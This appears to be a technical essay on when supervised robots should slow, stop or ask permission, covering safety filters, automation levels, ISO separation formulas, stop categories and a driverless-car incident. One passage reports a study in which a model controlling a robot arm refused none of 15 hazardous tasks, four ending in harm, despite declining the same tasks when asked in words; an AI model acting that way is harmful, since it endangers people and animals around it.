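# When a robot should ask rather than act: slowing, stopping and requesting permission under human supervision

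## What a robot can do between acting and stopping

A supervised robot works on its own for stretches of time while a person, the supervisor, can watch it, answer its questions and step in. Its planning software repeatedly proposes a next action, and part of the controller has to decide whether the robot carries it out as planned. Besides proceeding or stopping, the robot has at least three other options: slowing down, changing the movement or asking the supervisor.

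A wheeled robot with one arm picks stock in a warehouse. It is driving down an aisle to fetch a carton when a worker steps out from between the shelves and crouches to read a label. Twenty minutes later, the robot reaches a shelf where it has to collect a box, and its camera shows a dark stain spreading from under it. Nothing in the robot's instructions covers leaking boxes. The liquid might be fruit juice or solvent, and the site may leave spills to trained staff.

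While the aisle is empty, the robot proceeds with its planned movement unchanged. When the worker appears, it can slow down on the same path to keep the gap between them above the separation distance, the minimum that lets it halt before contact. It can also alter the movement by swinging to the far side of the aisle or folding in its arm. At the box, it can ask by sending the supervisor a permission request, and the answer determines whether the lift goes ahead. Or it can stop, which leaves it in a fallback state such as standing still or parking clear of the aisle. Reaching that state sometimes takes more driving, as when a car has to get to the side of the road, according to guidance from the University of York. The robot can combine these responses, for example by holding still in front of the shelf while a request is open, or by creeping past the worker on a wider path.

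### The modulation layer

A modulation layer is the part of a controller that sits between a proposed action and its execution. It can pass, slow, alter, hold or block the action. The proposed action is whatever the robot's planner or learned policy would do if nothing intervened. No standard defines the term, and engineers have several other names for parts of the layer.

The inputs the layer needs depend on the problem. *SEO* (2023), a paper on neural controllers for vehicles, describes a steering filter that takes the distance and angle to an obstacle and the proposed steering command, and corrects the command if it is unsafe. Those inputs would be enough for the crouching worker but not for the box, because measuring distance cannot show whether the site lets robots handle leaks. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026), a set of lessons from building interactive robots, lists more things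 a check can examine: the purpose of an action, the person it concerns, the origin and age of the evidence, permissions, the order of steps and the intended outcome. It also warns that fields the model fills in itself are not evidence. If the picking policy writes "lift permitted" into its own output, the layer still has to check the permission in a record that the policy cannot edit.

Systems differ in what they do when they block an action. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), the runtime layer replaces a rejected action with zero motion whenever a monitored point on the robot enters a forbidden zone widened by an 8 cm margin. On a single arm, this zeroes all seven dimensions of the command, including the gripper, so a robot about to release a dripping box over a tray would neither move its arm nor release the box. The design also calls for retries, alternative skills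 and safe aborts, but the released code contains none of them. *ROSClaw* (2026), which connects language models to robots, runs allowed actions and answers a blocked one with a signal that forces the model to plan again. A working layer probably needs both responses, because zero motion covers only the current instant and the robot still needs a plan for what to do next.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the task step from the control tick. "Lift the box" is one task step. A lower-level controller turns it into a continuous signal of joint positions, velocities or torques, which runs until the next task step begins. The robot can slow or alter its motion at the control ticks, many times a second, but it asks permission for a task step, and a person takes seconds or minutes to answer. If a controller updates 100 times a second and the supervisor takes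 40 seconds, the controller updates 4,000 times before the answer arrives. The robot therefore cannot handle the request inside the motion loop, and it needs something safe to do for the whole wait. It also has to keep running the motion checks after the supervisor says yes, because the worker may have come back in the meantime.

"Safety filter" is the closest established name for the fast part. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes such a filter as one that detects candidate actions that could lead to a future violation and modifies them to preserve safety. The filter has to look ahead because driving at full speed towards the worker breaks no rule while the gap is large, yet it can carry the robot into a position from which no braking will avoid contact. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses the term for three methods and compares them by the conditions under which each leaves the proposed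 action alone. Aerospace engineers tend to speak of runtime assurance, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and colleagues, 2021) presents as a family of safety-filtering approaches. "Supervisory control" covers the human end, where a person hands tasks to a machine and monitors it. Newer labels lean towards permission, such as "runtime action authorization", a line of work reviewed in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026). Software agents that ask before they run a command have the same kind of layer.

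### Why the responses are not degrees of caution

Whether slowing down or asking helps depends on the problem, so the five options can't simply be ranked from bold to careful, with proceeding at one end, stopping at the other and asking near the stop. In the warehouse case, if the site forbids robots to lift leaking stock, the robot may not lift the box even at a quarter of normal speed. If it asks about the worker, the worker will have moved by the time the supervisor has looked at the picture, and the answer will be out of date.

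Slowing down or changing path reduces physical risk by making harm less likely or less severe. Asking helps when the robot lacks knowledge or authority. A robot with authority over every carton in the zone might still be unable to tell a leak from a shadow, and a second camera angle could resolve that. But if it correctly identifies the liquid as solvent and has no authority to touch it, better sensing won't help, because authority has to come from a person who has it or a rule that grants it.

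A robot should stop when it has no acceptable movement left. Chen and colleagues define feasible actions as those that fit in the time available and satisfy limits on geometry (the arm can reach without collision), dynamics (the motors can deliver the motion) and safety. If no feasible action would work, the robot has to go to its fallback state. Their definition doesn't include permission as a separate condition, so a lift can meet every condition without anyone having authorised it. Stopping is also not always the careful choice, because a robot that freezes in a narrow aisle may block the worker's way out, and one that freezes while holding a dripping box makes the spill worse.

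A layer that checks a robot's actions could be good at blocking disallowed actions before they start but bad at catching problems once an action is under way, or the reverse. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) sets out a separate experiment for each ability. In the first, the proposed actions break a policy through missing permissions, forbidden zones, restricted objects or disallowed modes. The experiment measures how many of these the layer intercepts and how many legitimate requests it wrongly rejects. The second begins with an action the layer has allowed, which is then disturbed when a person enters the workspace or the force goes over its limit. Its measures include how quickly the layer detects the problem and how often the robot carries on unsafely.

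Some direct evidence suggests that a robot can move carefully without considering whether it needs permission. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) gave a model in control of a low-cost robot arm hazardous tasks involving vitamins, a cat and a knife. The model refused in none of the 15 trials. Four ended in the harm, and the other 11 failed because the arm could not manage the manipulation. When a separate check posed the tasks as questions, the model declined. Asked about a knife in a toy basket, it warned of cuts, and most of its answers proposed keeping the item apart and asking an adult, which the acting policy never did. Fifteen trials are too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely (the paper's interval runs from 0 to 20%), but the logs are more informative. Of 44 cautious sentences, 42 concerned the robot's own motion, such as raising the gripper so as not to drag the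 blade. The harm itself came up in only 3 of 464 calls.

A robot can also ask too often. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) observe in *When Exceptions Are the Norm* that a care robot that needed approval for each motor movement would be a burden to the person it serves. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* lists the loss of useful autonomy as a drawback of requiring approval indiscriminately.

### Levels of automation

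The best-known attempt to describe how a person and a machine share a decision uses a single scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. It regarded fully autonomous vehicles as out of reach at the time and looked for arrangements that would bring some of the benefit of autonomy. Its scale has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores the person. Most readers know a condensed form that goes back to *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Here is that form, applied to the leaking box.

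| Level | Who decides | At the leaking box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The supervisor works out what to do and drives the arm |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | The screen lists lift, leave, photograph, call staff and so on |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The screen shows "lift" and "leave" |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The screen shows "leave" |
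| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The robot lifts only after a yes |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto | The robot lifts after 30 seconds unless someone says no |
| 7 | The computer acts, then must inform the person | The robot lifts and sends a report |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person if asked | The robot lifts and keeps a log |
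| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person if it decides to | The robot lifts and its software selects what to report |
| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person | The robot lifts and takes no instructions |

The 2000 paper also applied the levels separately to four types of activity: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. This describes the warehouse robot better than a single level would, because the robot can photograph the stain without consulting anyone and estimate what the liquid is with little help, but still need permission before lifting.

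The table has no row for slowing or altering, because its levels describe who makes a choice, not how fast the arm then moves. The levels also apply more narrowly than people often assume. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) found that the 1978 table's title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers applied it to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels are in order at all. A computer that only fetches the options looks subordinate, but it holds much of the power if it filters them and the person has no other way to learn what they are. At level 3, for example, a supervisor who sees only "lift" and "leave" cannot choose "call the spill team".

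Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, used a version of the scale with nine levels instead of ten to argue that keeping a person in the loop is a matter of degree. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), he later explained that he had never intended the levels as a prescription for design. They are still useful for describing one decision at a time, and most of the practical problems arise at the boundary between levels 5 and 6.

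### Consent, objection and silence

At level 5 the robot acts only after the supervisor consents, while at level 6 it acts unless the supervisor objects. Aviation researchers call these management by consent and management by exception. The two rules give the same result when the supervisor replies in time, since the robot lifts after a yes and doesn't after a no. If nobody replies, it lifts only at level 6.

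If the supervisor doesn't reply, a robot under a consent rule keeps waiting or goes to its fallback state, while a robot under an objection rule lifts the box when the time runs out. The supervisor may have read the notice and agreed, been busy with another robot, or stepped away, or the network may have dropped the message. An objection rule allows the lift in all four cases, whereas a consent rule wastes time in the first but prevents an unauthorised lift in the other three.

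The wording of level 6 has changed. In the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed version gives the person a restricted time to veto. The change replaces an assurance of enough time with a limit on it. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original table lists functions for requesting, selecting, approving, starting and telling, but none for stopping, even though level 6 cannot work without one. Sheridan raises a related worry for air traffic controllers, who must drop an unrelated task, observe the situation, understand it, make a decision and communicate it. All of these steps use up time in the veto window. If the window is 30 seconds and the supervisor first sees the notice after 25, only five seconds remain to object.

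The law has long dealt with silence, and Sarathy and colleagues use one part of it, the law of intentional torts (deliberate acts for which one person can owe another damages), as a guide for robot design. They do not suggest that robots have legal standing. Actual consent is a person's real willingness. Apparent consent exists when the person was not willing but the actor reasonably believed otherwise. Presumed consent exists when the actor knows that the person has not agreed but reasonably believes they would if asked, as when someone pushes a child out of the path of a car. In one of their examples, a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes a route through a district she associates with past trauma. The driver could perhaps claim apparent consent, but any consent the passenger has given is reluctant at best.

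A supervisor who opened the notice and let the time run out is in roughly the passenger's position. One who never saw it has not given even apparent consent, so the robot would be relying on presumed consent. That carries a heavier burden because the actor has to justify the contact, for instance by showing that it was minor and customary. Backing half a metre away from the shelf to clear the aisle would pass that test in most warehouses, and an objection rule suits it well, but lifting a container of unknown liquid would not pass.

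In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a hospital cleaner may throw out a patient's empty food containers without asking, because the cleaner's role implies the patient's agreement. That agreement doesn't extend to the greeting cards beside them. A picking robot's role similarly gives it standing permission to handle intact cartons, so a supervisor shouldn't have to approve each one, but that permission doesn't cover this leaking box. Whether the robot needs consent or can proceed unless someone objects therefore depends on the action and its circumstances. The same robot can need approval to lift the box but be free to back away unless the supervisor objects. A supervisor can also withdraw consent at any time or attach a condition such as "only if the base is dry", so the modulation layer has to be able to interrupt a lift that it has already allowed.

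## When slowing or changing the movement is enough

When the worker crouches in the aisle, the robot already has permission to drive there. The only problem is that it could hit the worker, and the controller can calculate how to avoid that without asking anyone. The calculation requires the distance to the worker, how fast the gap could close and how hard the robot can brake.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

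Speed and separation monitoring requires a robot to stay far enough from a person that it can stop before they touch. If the person approaches, the robot slows down, which reduces the distance it must keep. ISO, the international standards body, set out the method in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with workers. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification as the first comprehensive framework for such work, which the 2011 robot standards had not addressed.

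ISO (2025) has since moved most of those requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot applications and robot cells. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L covers the separation distance. The annex is normative, so an installation has to follow it to conform. The standard only partly covers the warehouse robot. Warehouses count as industrial environments and an arm on a mobile platform counts as an industrial robot, but the standard excludes hazards from the platform's mobility. The same sum works for a moving base because the physics is the same, but ISO 10218-2 doesn't require it there.

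Let *w* be the person's walking speed, *v* the robot's speed towards them, *t* the robot's reaction time, *a* its braking rate and *A* the allowances for error. The separation distance is then:

S = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + A

The robot takes *t* seconds to react, covering *vt* at full speed, and another *v/a* seconds to brake to a stop, covering *v²/(2a)*. The formula assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot throughout. The allowances cover how far a hand or foot can intrude before the sensors detect it, plus the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The sum below uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and allowances of 0.2 m.

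| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot is at rest | 0.80 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.01 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | 1.30 m | 0.56 m |

When the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, the person's walking accounts for 0.80 m of the 1.30 m, far more than the robot's braking. Driving slowly helps mostly because it gives the person less time to walk before the robot stops. But even at zero speed the formula requires 0.36 m, which is 0.16 m for the person's movement during the reaction time plus 0.20 m of allowances. The robot can work closer only with faster or more accurate sensing, or under a rule that permits contact.

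Engineers also run the formula backwards, from the measured gap to the highest permitted speed:

v = √(w² + a²t² + 2a(S − A)) − at − w

With the same numbers, the robot may drive at 1.56 m/s when the worker is 2.0 m away and at 0.72 m/s when the worker is 1.0 m away, and it must be stationary when the worker is 0.36 m away.

The separation distance depends heavily on the walking speed the engineer assumes. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small. With the robot moving at 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 s, a stopping time of 0.15 s and allowances totalling 0.12 m, the distance is about 0.35 m if the arm brakes evenly. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, it would be 0.53 m.

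*Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes external observer systems that engineers build into the work cell to supply these measurements. If the cell uses a fixed protective zone, someone must also choose its size. A larger zone lets the robot move faster, but more passers-by will enter it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) maps where operators stand and proposes a size that balances robot speed against distance. The proposal goes to the people who do the risk assessment, never directly to the robot controller.

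### When the robot may touch a person

Some tasks, such as handing over a tool, bring people and robots within reach of each other. Power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch a person as long as the contact stays below thresholds for pain and injury. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses one condition for both this method and speed and separation monitoring: either no collision can occur, or the robot's kinetic energy is no higher than a safe value. Under speed and separation monitoring that value is zero, so the robot must have stopped by the time a collision becomes possible.

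*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the energy threshold into another speed limit, using the maximum force *F* on a body region, the region's stiffness *k*, and the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Treated as a spring, the region stores F²/(2k) of energy when pressed with force *F*. Setting this equal to the impact energy, ½μv², gives a maximum speed of v = F/√(μk), where μ is the product of the two masses divided by their sum, so a heavier arm has to move more slowly.

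*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checked a factory robot's total kinetic energy against limits of 0.49 J for a person's hand, 1.30 J for the lower arm, 1.50 J for the upper arm and 1.60 J for the chest. Total kinetic energy is a stricter measure than the energy transferred in an impact. The robot peaked at 0.295 J, 60% of the hand limit. The check left out the head and face because the robot worked below 1.2 m, under average head height. To meet the head limit as well, the robot would have had to lower its slow-down speed from 70% of nominal to about 43%, which would cut its energy by more than 60% because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. By the same measure, an arm with 10 kg of moving mass reaches the hand limit at about 0.31 m/s, or 0.26 m/s when holding a 5 kg carton.

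The surroundings also affect the limit, because a hand pinned against a shelf can't move away from the robot. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) classifies each possible contact as free or clamping and allows much more energy in free contacts. In its pendulum tests, the measured energy stayed within the allowed amount for every mass. The warehouse arm might therefore keep its speed beside a worker in the open aisle but have to slow down when the worker has racking behind them.

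### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a rule that the controller can apply to any movement. The function, *h*, is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. The controller must keep *h* from falling faster than a constant times *h*, so the robot must approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer.

Suppose the robot drives straight at a stationary pallet and may come no closer than 0.5 m. The margin *h* is the distance minus 0.5 m, and it falls at exactly the robot's speed, so the rule becomes:

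speed ≤ k × (distance − 0.5 m)

With *k* set to 1 per second, the limit is 1.0 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m and zero at 0.5 m. If the planner proposes 0.6 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 1.5 m and cuts it to 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m. A robot that follows the limit exactly loses about 63% of its remaining margin every second, so it never reaches 0.5 m.

The constant *k* has to be low enough that the robot can brake as hard as the speed limit requires. Following the limit takes a deceleration of *k*² times the margin, which is 1 m/s² at a margin of 1.0 m when *k* is 1. Doubling *k* would allow 2.0 m/s at the same margin but require 4 m/s², more than a robot that brakes at 2.5 m/s² can deliver. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* makes the general point that a limit based on geometry alone doesn't guarantee that the robot has a command that can keep it within the limit.

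If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot, the margin also shrinks at the walking speed, *w*, and the limit becomes *k* × margin − *w*. At 1.5 m from a worker approaching at 1.6 m/s, the limit is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away. When the robot can move in more than one direction, the filter selects the command closest to the proposed one that obeys the rule. The same calculation can therefore slow the robot, change its direction or both. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines safety filters this way.

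In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) built a barrier function from the separation rule and compared it with the ordinary speed limit on a UR10e, an industrial arm. The ordinary limit assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed. The barrier function uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur if the robot braked now. They put it into two controllers, one free to leave the planned path and one that slows down and stays near it, and tested the controllers in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds.

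| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Mean speed as a share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed limit | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Barrier function, slowing near the path | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

The runs replayed recorded human movement, so the simulated person could not react to the robot, and the difference between 41 and 789 laps may not carry over to a real cell. On the physical arm, the mean tracking error was 1.1 cm for the near-path controller and 2.3 cm for the other. In that test, the arm sometimes kept moving towards the person while the predicted gap was below the minimum, because the person moved faster than the arm could reverse. Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but this test shows that the guarantee depends on the person moving as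 predicted and the arm responding in time. They suggest a larger allowance as a remedy. When the near-path controller finds no command that meets all its limits, it brakes as hard as the motors allow (the next section covers the standard types of stop).

### Checking that a safe continuation exists

Finding a suitable *h* in advance is hard for a robot with complicated dynamics and limited brakes. A predictive safety filter avoids this problem by planning. It treats a state as safe if it can find a plan that keeps the robot within its limits and ends somewhere the robot can remain indefinitely, such as at rest in a clear part of the aisle. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) contrasts this approach with reachability analysis, which computes the whole set of safe states beforehand, and with barrier functions, which describe that set with a formula.

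At every update, the filter predicts where the proposed action would take the robot and looks for such a plan from there. If it finds one, it passes the action unchanged. Otherwise, it searches for the smallest change to the action that makes a plan possible. The robot carries out only the first step, and the filter then repeats the check with new measurements. If a later search finds nothing better, the robot can still follow the rest of the last valid plan, provided the model used to make that plan was right.

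In the aisle, suppose the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s, updates ten times a second and is 1.5 m from a worker who might walk towards it at 1.6 m/s. The planner proposes holding the speed. After a tenth of a second the gap could be down to 1.24 m, but the robot would need 1.30 m to stop, so the filter rejects the command. If the robot slows to 0.95 m/s instead, it would need 1.24 m, which matches the remaining gap. A simpler method, model predictive shielding, tests the proposed action followed by a fixed backup manoeuvre and runs the backup if the test fails, rather than searching for the smallest change. With full braking as the backup, the robot would be down to 0.75 m/s after the same tenth of a second.

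These methods can block safe actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* attributes this to testing whether the backup would work instead of whether the proposed movement would stay safe. For example, the planner might propose a wide swing that never brings the robot near the worker, but braking halfway through would leave the robot too close. A filter whose only backup is braking would reject the swing. The gatekeeper method reduces the problem by searching for the latest moment the robot could still switch to its backup. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) checks several backups in parallel and reports tests on a wheeled rover among pedestrians and in five simulation studies.

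Looking ahead matters most at high speed. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested a learned predictive filter in a real car while a person tried to race it around an oval track. Near the edge of the track, the filter changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians, about 34 degrees at the road wheels. It also slowed the car before the turn, while the car was still well positioned but would soon have been going too fast to make it around.

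### Filters on learned policies

When a robot's policy has been learned from demonstrations, a filter that pushes the arm off its intended path can put it in positions that the demonstrations never contained, where the policy may behave erratically. Römer and colleagues therefore keep the arm on its path and change only its speed. Their filter, PACS, turns each batch of predicted actions into a continuous trajectory, then checks up to 1,000 times a second whether the robot could follow the next piece and still stop safely. They also leave speed out of the policy's inputs, so that slowing the arm doesn't itself produce inputs unlike those in the training data.

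In simulation, with 100 runs per setting and an object moving across the table, PACS completed 69% of tasks under the separation rule and 72% under the energy rule. A control barrier function that pushed the arm aside completed 4%, and an unsafe controller with no filter completed 91%. Römer and colleagues also tested PACS on real arms that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork of food into someone's mouth. They report that task success on these arms was 37% higher with PACS than with reactive filters.

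Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (*VLPSA*, 2026) got much better results from a barrier function that does alter the path. They tested it in simulation on a policy that takes camera images and written instructions, in scenes with obstacles near the target or on the way to it. The barrier function raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, the task success rate from 49.1% to 55.5%, and the share of runs that succeeded without a collision from 18.3% to 52.1%. An earlier filter that protected only the end of the arm did about as well on the last measure, at 54.4%, but had roughly three times as many collisions.

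The two studies used different tasks and different barrier functions, so we can't tell from their success rates which approach is better. The obstacles probably explain part of the difference. Braking along the path works when a person is passing through, because the way soon clears, but a bottle in front of the target stays there, so the robot has to go around it. Wilkinson and colleagues also track the policy's planned trajectory as a whole instead of correcting each action separately, which keeps the arm closer to the plan.

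A filter's performance also depends on the information it has. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the calculation, the share of collision-free runs fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. In a demonstration on a physical Franka FR3 arm, the filter kept a positive margin while the robot put a banana in a bowl twice, as a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, but the demonstration gives no success rate. The guarantee holds only if the sensors never underestimate the space that obstacles occupy.

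### What the calculations leave open

The robot at the shelf with the leaking box could pass every check in this section. The aisle is empty, the arm's energy is low and the robot can stop at any moment during the lift. It would still need permission to lift the box. ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover the load either, since its scope excludes materials whose nature could make them dangerous, such as acids.

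Engineers can add rules about objects, but someone has to write them down. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters that accept constraints stated in words and tested each on 50 scenes per task. The filters reduced collisions, but when they worked from images instead of exact obstacle positions, collision rates stayed high on grabbing and wiping tasks.

A safe continuation means that the robot can stay within its limits from now on, not that it can restore what it has already changed. If the wet cardboard gives way during the lift, the arm can halt at once with the margin intact, but the liquid will still spill onto the floor. A designer could limit the tilt of the box or keep a tray under it, but only if someone foresees the spill. A slow lift gives the robot more time to notice that the base is sagging, but by then it may already be too late to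 put the box down.

A filter can also leave the robot safe but stuck. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that barrier functions can guarantee safety without guaranteeing liveness, which means that the system makes progress. If a pillar stands directly between the robot and its goal, the filter removes the forward motion proposed by the planner and no sideways motion remains, so the robot stops. Mestres and colleagues proved that resting points of this kind lie on the edge of the safe region, and that choosing a different *h* or *k* doesn't remove them.

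Whether the robot stays there depends on the obstacle's shape and the controller. For a single round obstacle and a simple (linear) controller, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that the best possible outcome is one unstable resting point, which the robot can escape with a small sideways push. The paper's simulated controller initially had a resting point that drew in nearby trajectories, but after training, every trajectory in the test reached the goal. A dead end between two pallets is harder to escape because the robot returns to the same place after a small push. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) lists such deadlocks as a limitation of all filters that don't predict ahead.

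Predictive filters help only within their prediction horizon. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) used horizons of 1 and 2 seconds in simulation, which is too short to find a detour through the next aisle. Its filter considers several of the policy's candidate routes, not just the top-ranked one, so it can in principle switch sides when one is blocked. Wilkinson and colleagues saw a different kind of deadlock, in which the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching. More filtering can't fix that, because the policy has to choose another goal.

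The filter's measurements are much the same for a deadlocked robot as for one waiting for the crouching worker to finish reading a label. In both cases, the margin is positive or zero and the speed is zero. The worker will eventually move, but a pallet across the aisle may block the robot all night unless the robot finds another route or someone moves the pallet. The robot therefore needs a separate check for lack of progress, which can trigger a request.

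## When to stop, and how to stop safely

A robot with no safe movements left has to stop. Engineers can build a stop in several ways, which differ in what happens to the load in the gripper. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. The risk assessment and the machine's functional requirements determine which categories a machine needs, according to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls.

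### The three stop categories

A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. According to the *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a maker of industrial arms, each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. The company's arms stop this way when they exceed a safety limit or when the safety part of the controller has a fault, since a faulty controller may be unable to bring the arm to a controlled stop. Some machines coast after losing power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a page for users of its drives, tells people to stay out of the machine's range until it has stopped moving.

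In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm along its path and then lose power. Universal Robots cuts the power as soon as the arm stands still, whereas ABB's IRC5 controller cuts it after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a copy of the controller's manual on ManualsLib. An arm that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 0.4 seconds to stop from 1.0 m/s. From 3.0 m/s it would need 1.2 seconds, so a fixed one-second delay would cut the power while the arm was still moving.

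A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* specifies that the arm keeps to its trajectory while it brakes. The motors then hold it in position, and it can put down its load or carry on without restarting the drives. But a fault could move the powered arm while someone's hand is beside it. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor manufacturer's glossary entry, rules out category 2 for shutdowns when there is danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

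Suppose the warehouse arm has lifted the leaking box and is holding it half a metre above the shelf.

| Type of stop | Motor power | What happens to the arm and the box |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Cut at once | The arm may jerk off its path, which could tear the wet cardboard or shake the box loose |
| Category 1 | Cut after the arm has stopped | The arm halts smoothly and its brakes hold it, but it can't lower the box until someone restores power |
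| Category 2 | Kept | The arm halts smoothly and can still lower the box onto a tray |
| Monitored standstill | Kept, with a safety check for movement | The same as category 2, except that any unexpected movement cuts the power |

The gripper's behavior during a stop needs a separate decision. A spring-closed gripper keeps its grip without power, while a suction gripper drops its load when the vacuum fails. Under ISO's robot standards, grippers should not release a load dangerously when they lose energy. This protects anyone standing below, but a gripper that keeps holding a leaking box lets it drip until the stop ends.

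### Standing still beside a person

Monitored standstill lets a person work next to a robot whose motors still have power. The robot makes a category 2 stop, and a safety-rated part of the controller then checks that the robot stays still. If it moves, the controller triggers a category 0 stop. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for the robot itself, called this a safety-rated monitored stop.

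Monitoring the standstill addresses wenglor's concern about category 2, at least for protective stops. ISO 10218-1 distinguishes a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger when someone comes too close, from an emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button. A protective stop may leave the power on if the controller monitors the standstill, but an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

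A robot can also resume more easily from a monitored standstill. A worker can step up to the arm, peel a label off the box and walk away, and the arm can then continue by itself. A category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which describes the matching categories in NFPA 79, the US standard. Monitored standstill therefore suits a robot that is waiting a minute or two for a supervisor's answer. If the wait could last an hour, the robot should put its load down and then switch off its motors.

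### When standing still is dangerous

All three categories rely on a machine being safe at rest, which is true of an arm bolted to the floor. A robot on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If its weight is concentrated 1 m above its feet and it is leaning 5 degrees when its joints lock, it hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m in that time, so someone who was out of reach when the joints locked could be underneath the robot when it lands. Such a robot has to use its motors to sit, kneel or take hold of something before it cuts the power.

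ISO is developing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, which covers machines that balance on legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025. Until there is an agreed standard, each manufacturer has to justify what its robot does when it loses power or balance near people.

A drone can hover only while its battery lasts. If it has enough charge to hover for eight minutes, needs five to fly home and keeps one in reserve, the supervisor has two minutes to answer a request before the drone must head back. After that, its fallback state has to be landing at a nearby site. Many fallback states expire in this way, so the modulation layer needs each one's time limit before the robot starts to wait.

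A car can stay stopped for hours, but it may block other people or expose its passengers to traffic from behind. Stopping in a live lane can therefore be worse than driving another hundred metres to a parking bay.

### The minimal risk condition

The established term for a driverless car's fallback state is the minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, the system can ask a person in the car to take over and bring the car to this condition. At levels 4 and 5, which include driverless taxis, the system has to reach it without relying on a driver.

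Under J3016, where a car stops depends on what has gone wrong. It might halt in its current lane, pull out of traffic or return to its depot. A car with a failed sensor might still reach the roadside, but one that can no longer steer has to stop in its lane. In the standard's term "minimal risk condition", "minimal" means the lowest risk the car can still achieve, which may be far from zero. The definition centres on the risk of a crash, so a car can satisfy it while blocking an ambulance.

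### Stopped cars in the way of emergency crews

That happened in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026. A car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was driving to a passenger when it stopped across a street in front of an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that the car had found the road blocked and begun a U-turn, then yielded when the ambulance appeared mid-turn. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes video of the car inching forward without clearing the way. A police officer appeared to speak to the company through the car's speaker, then got in and drove it away.

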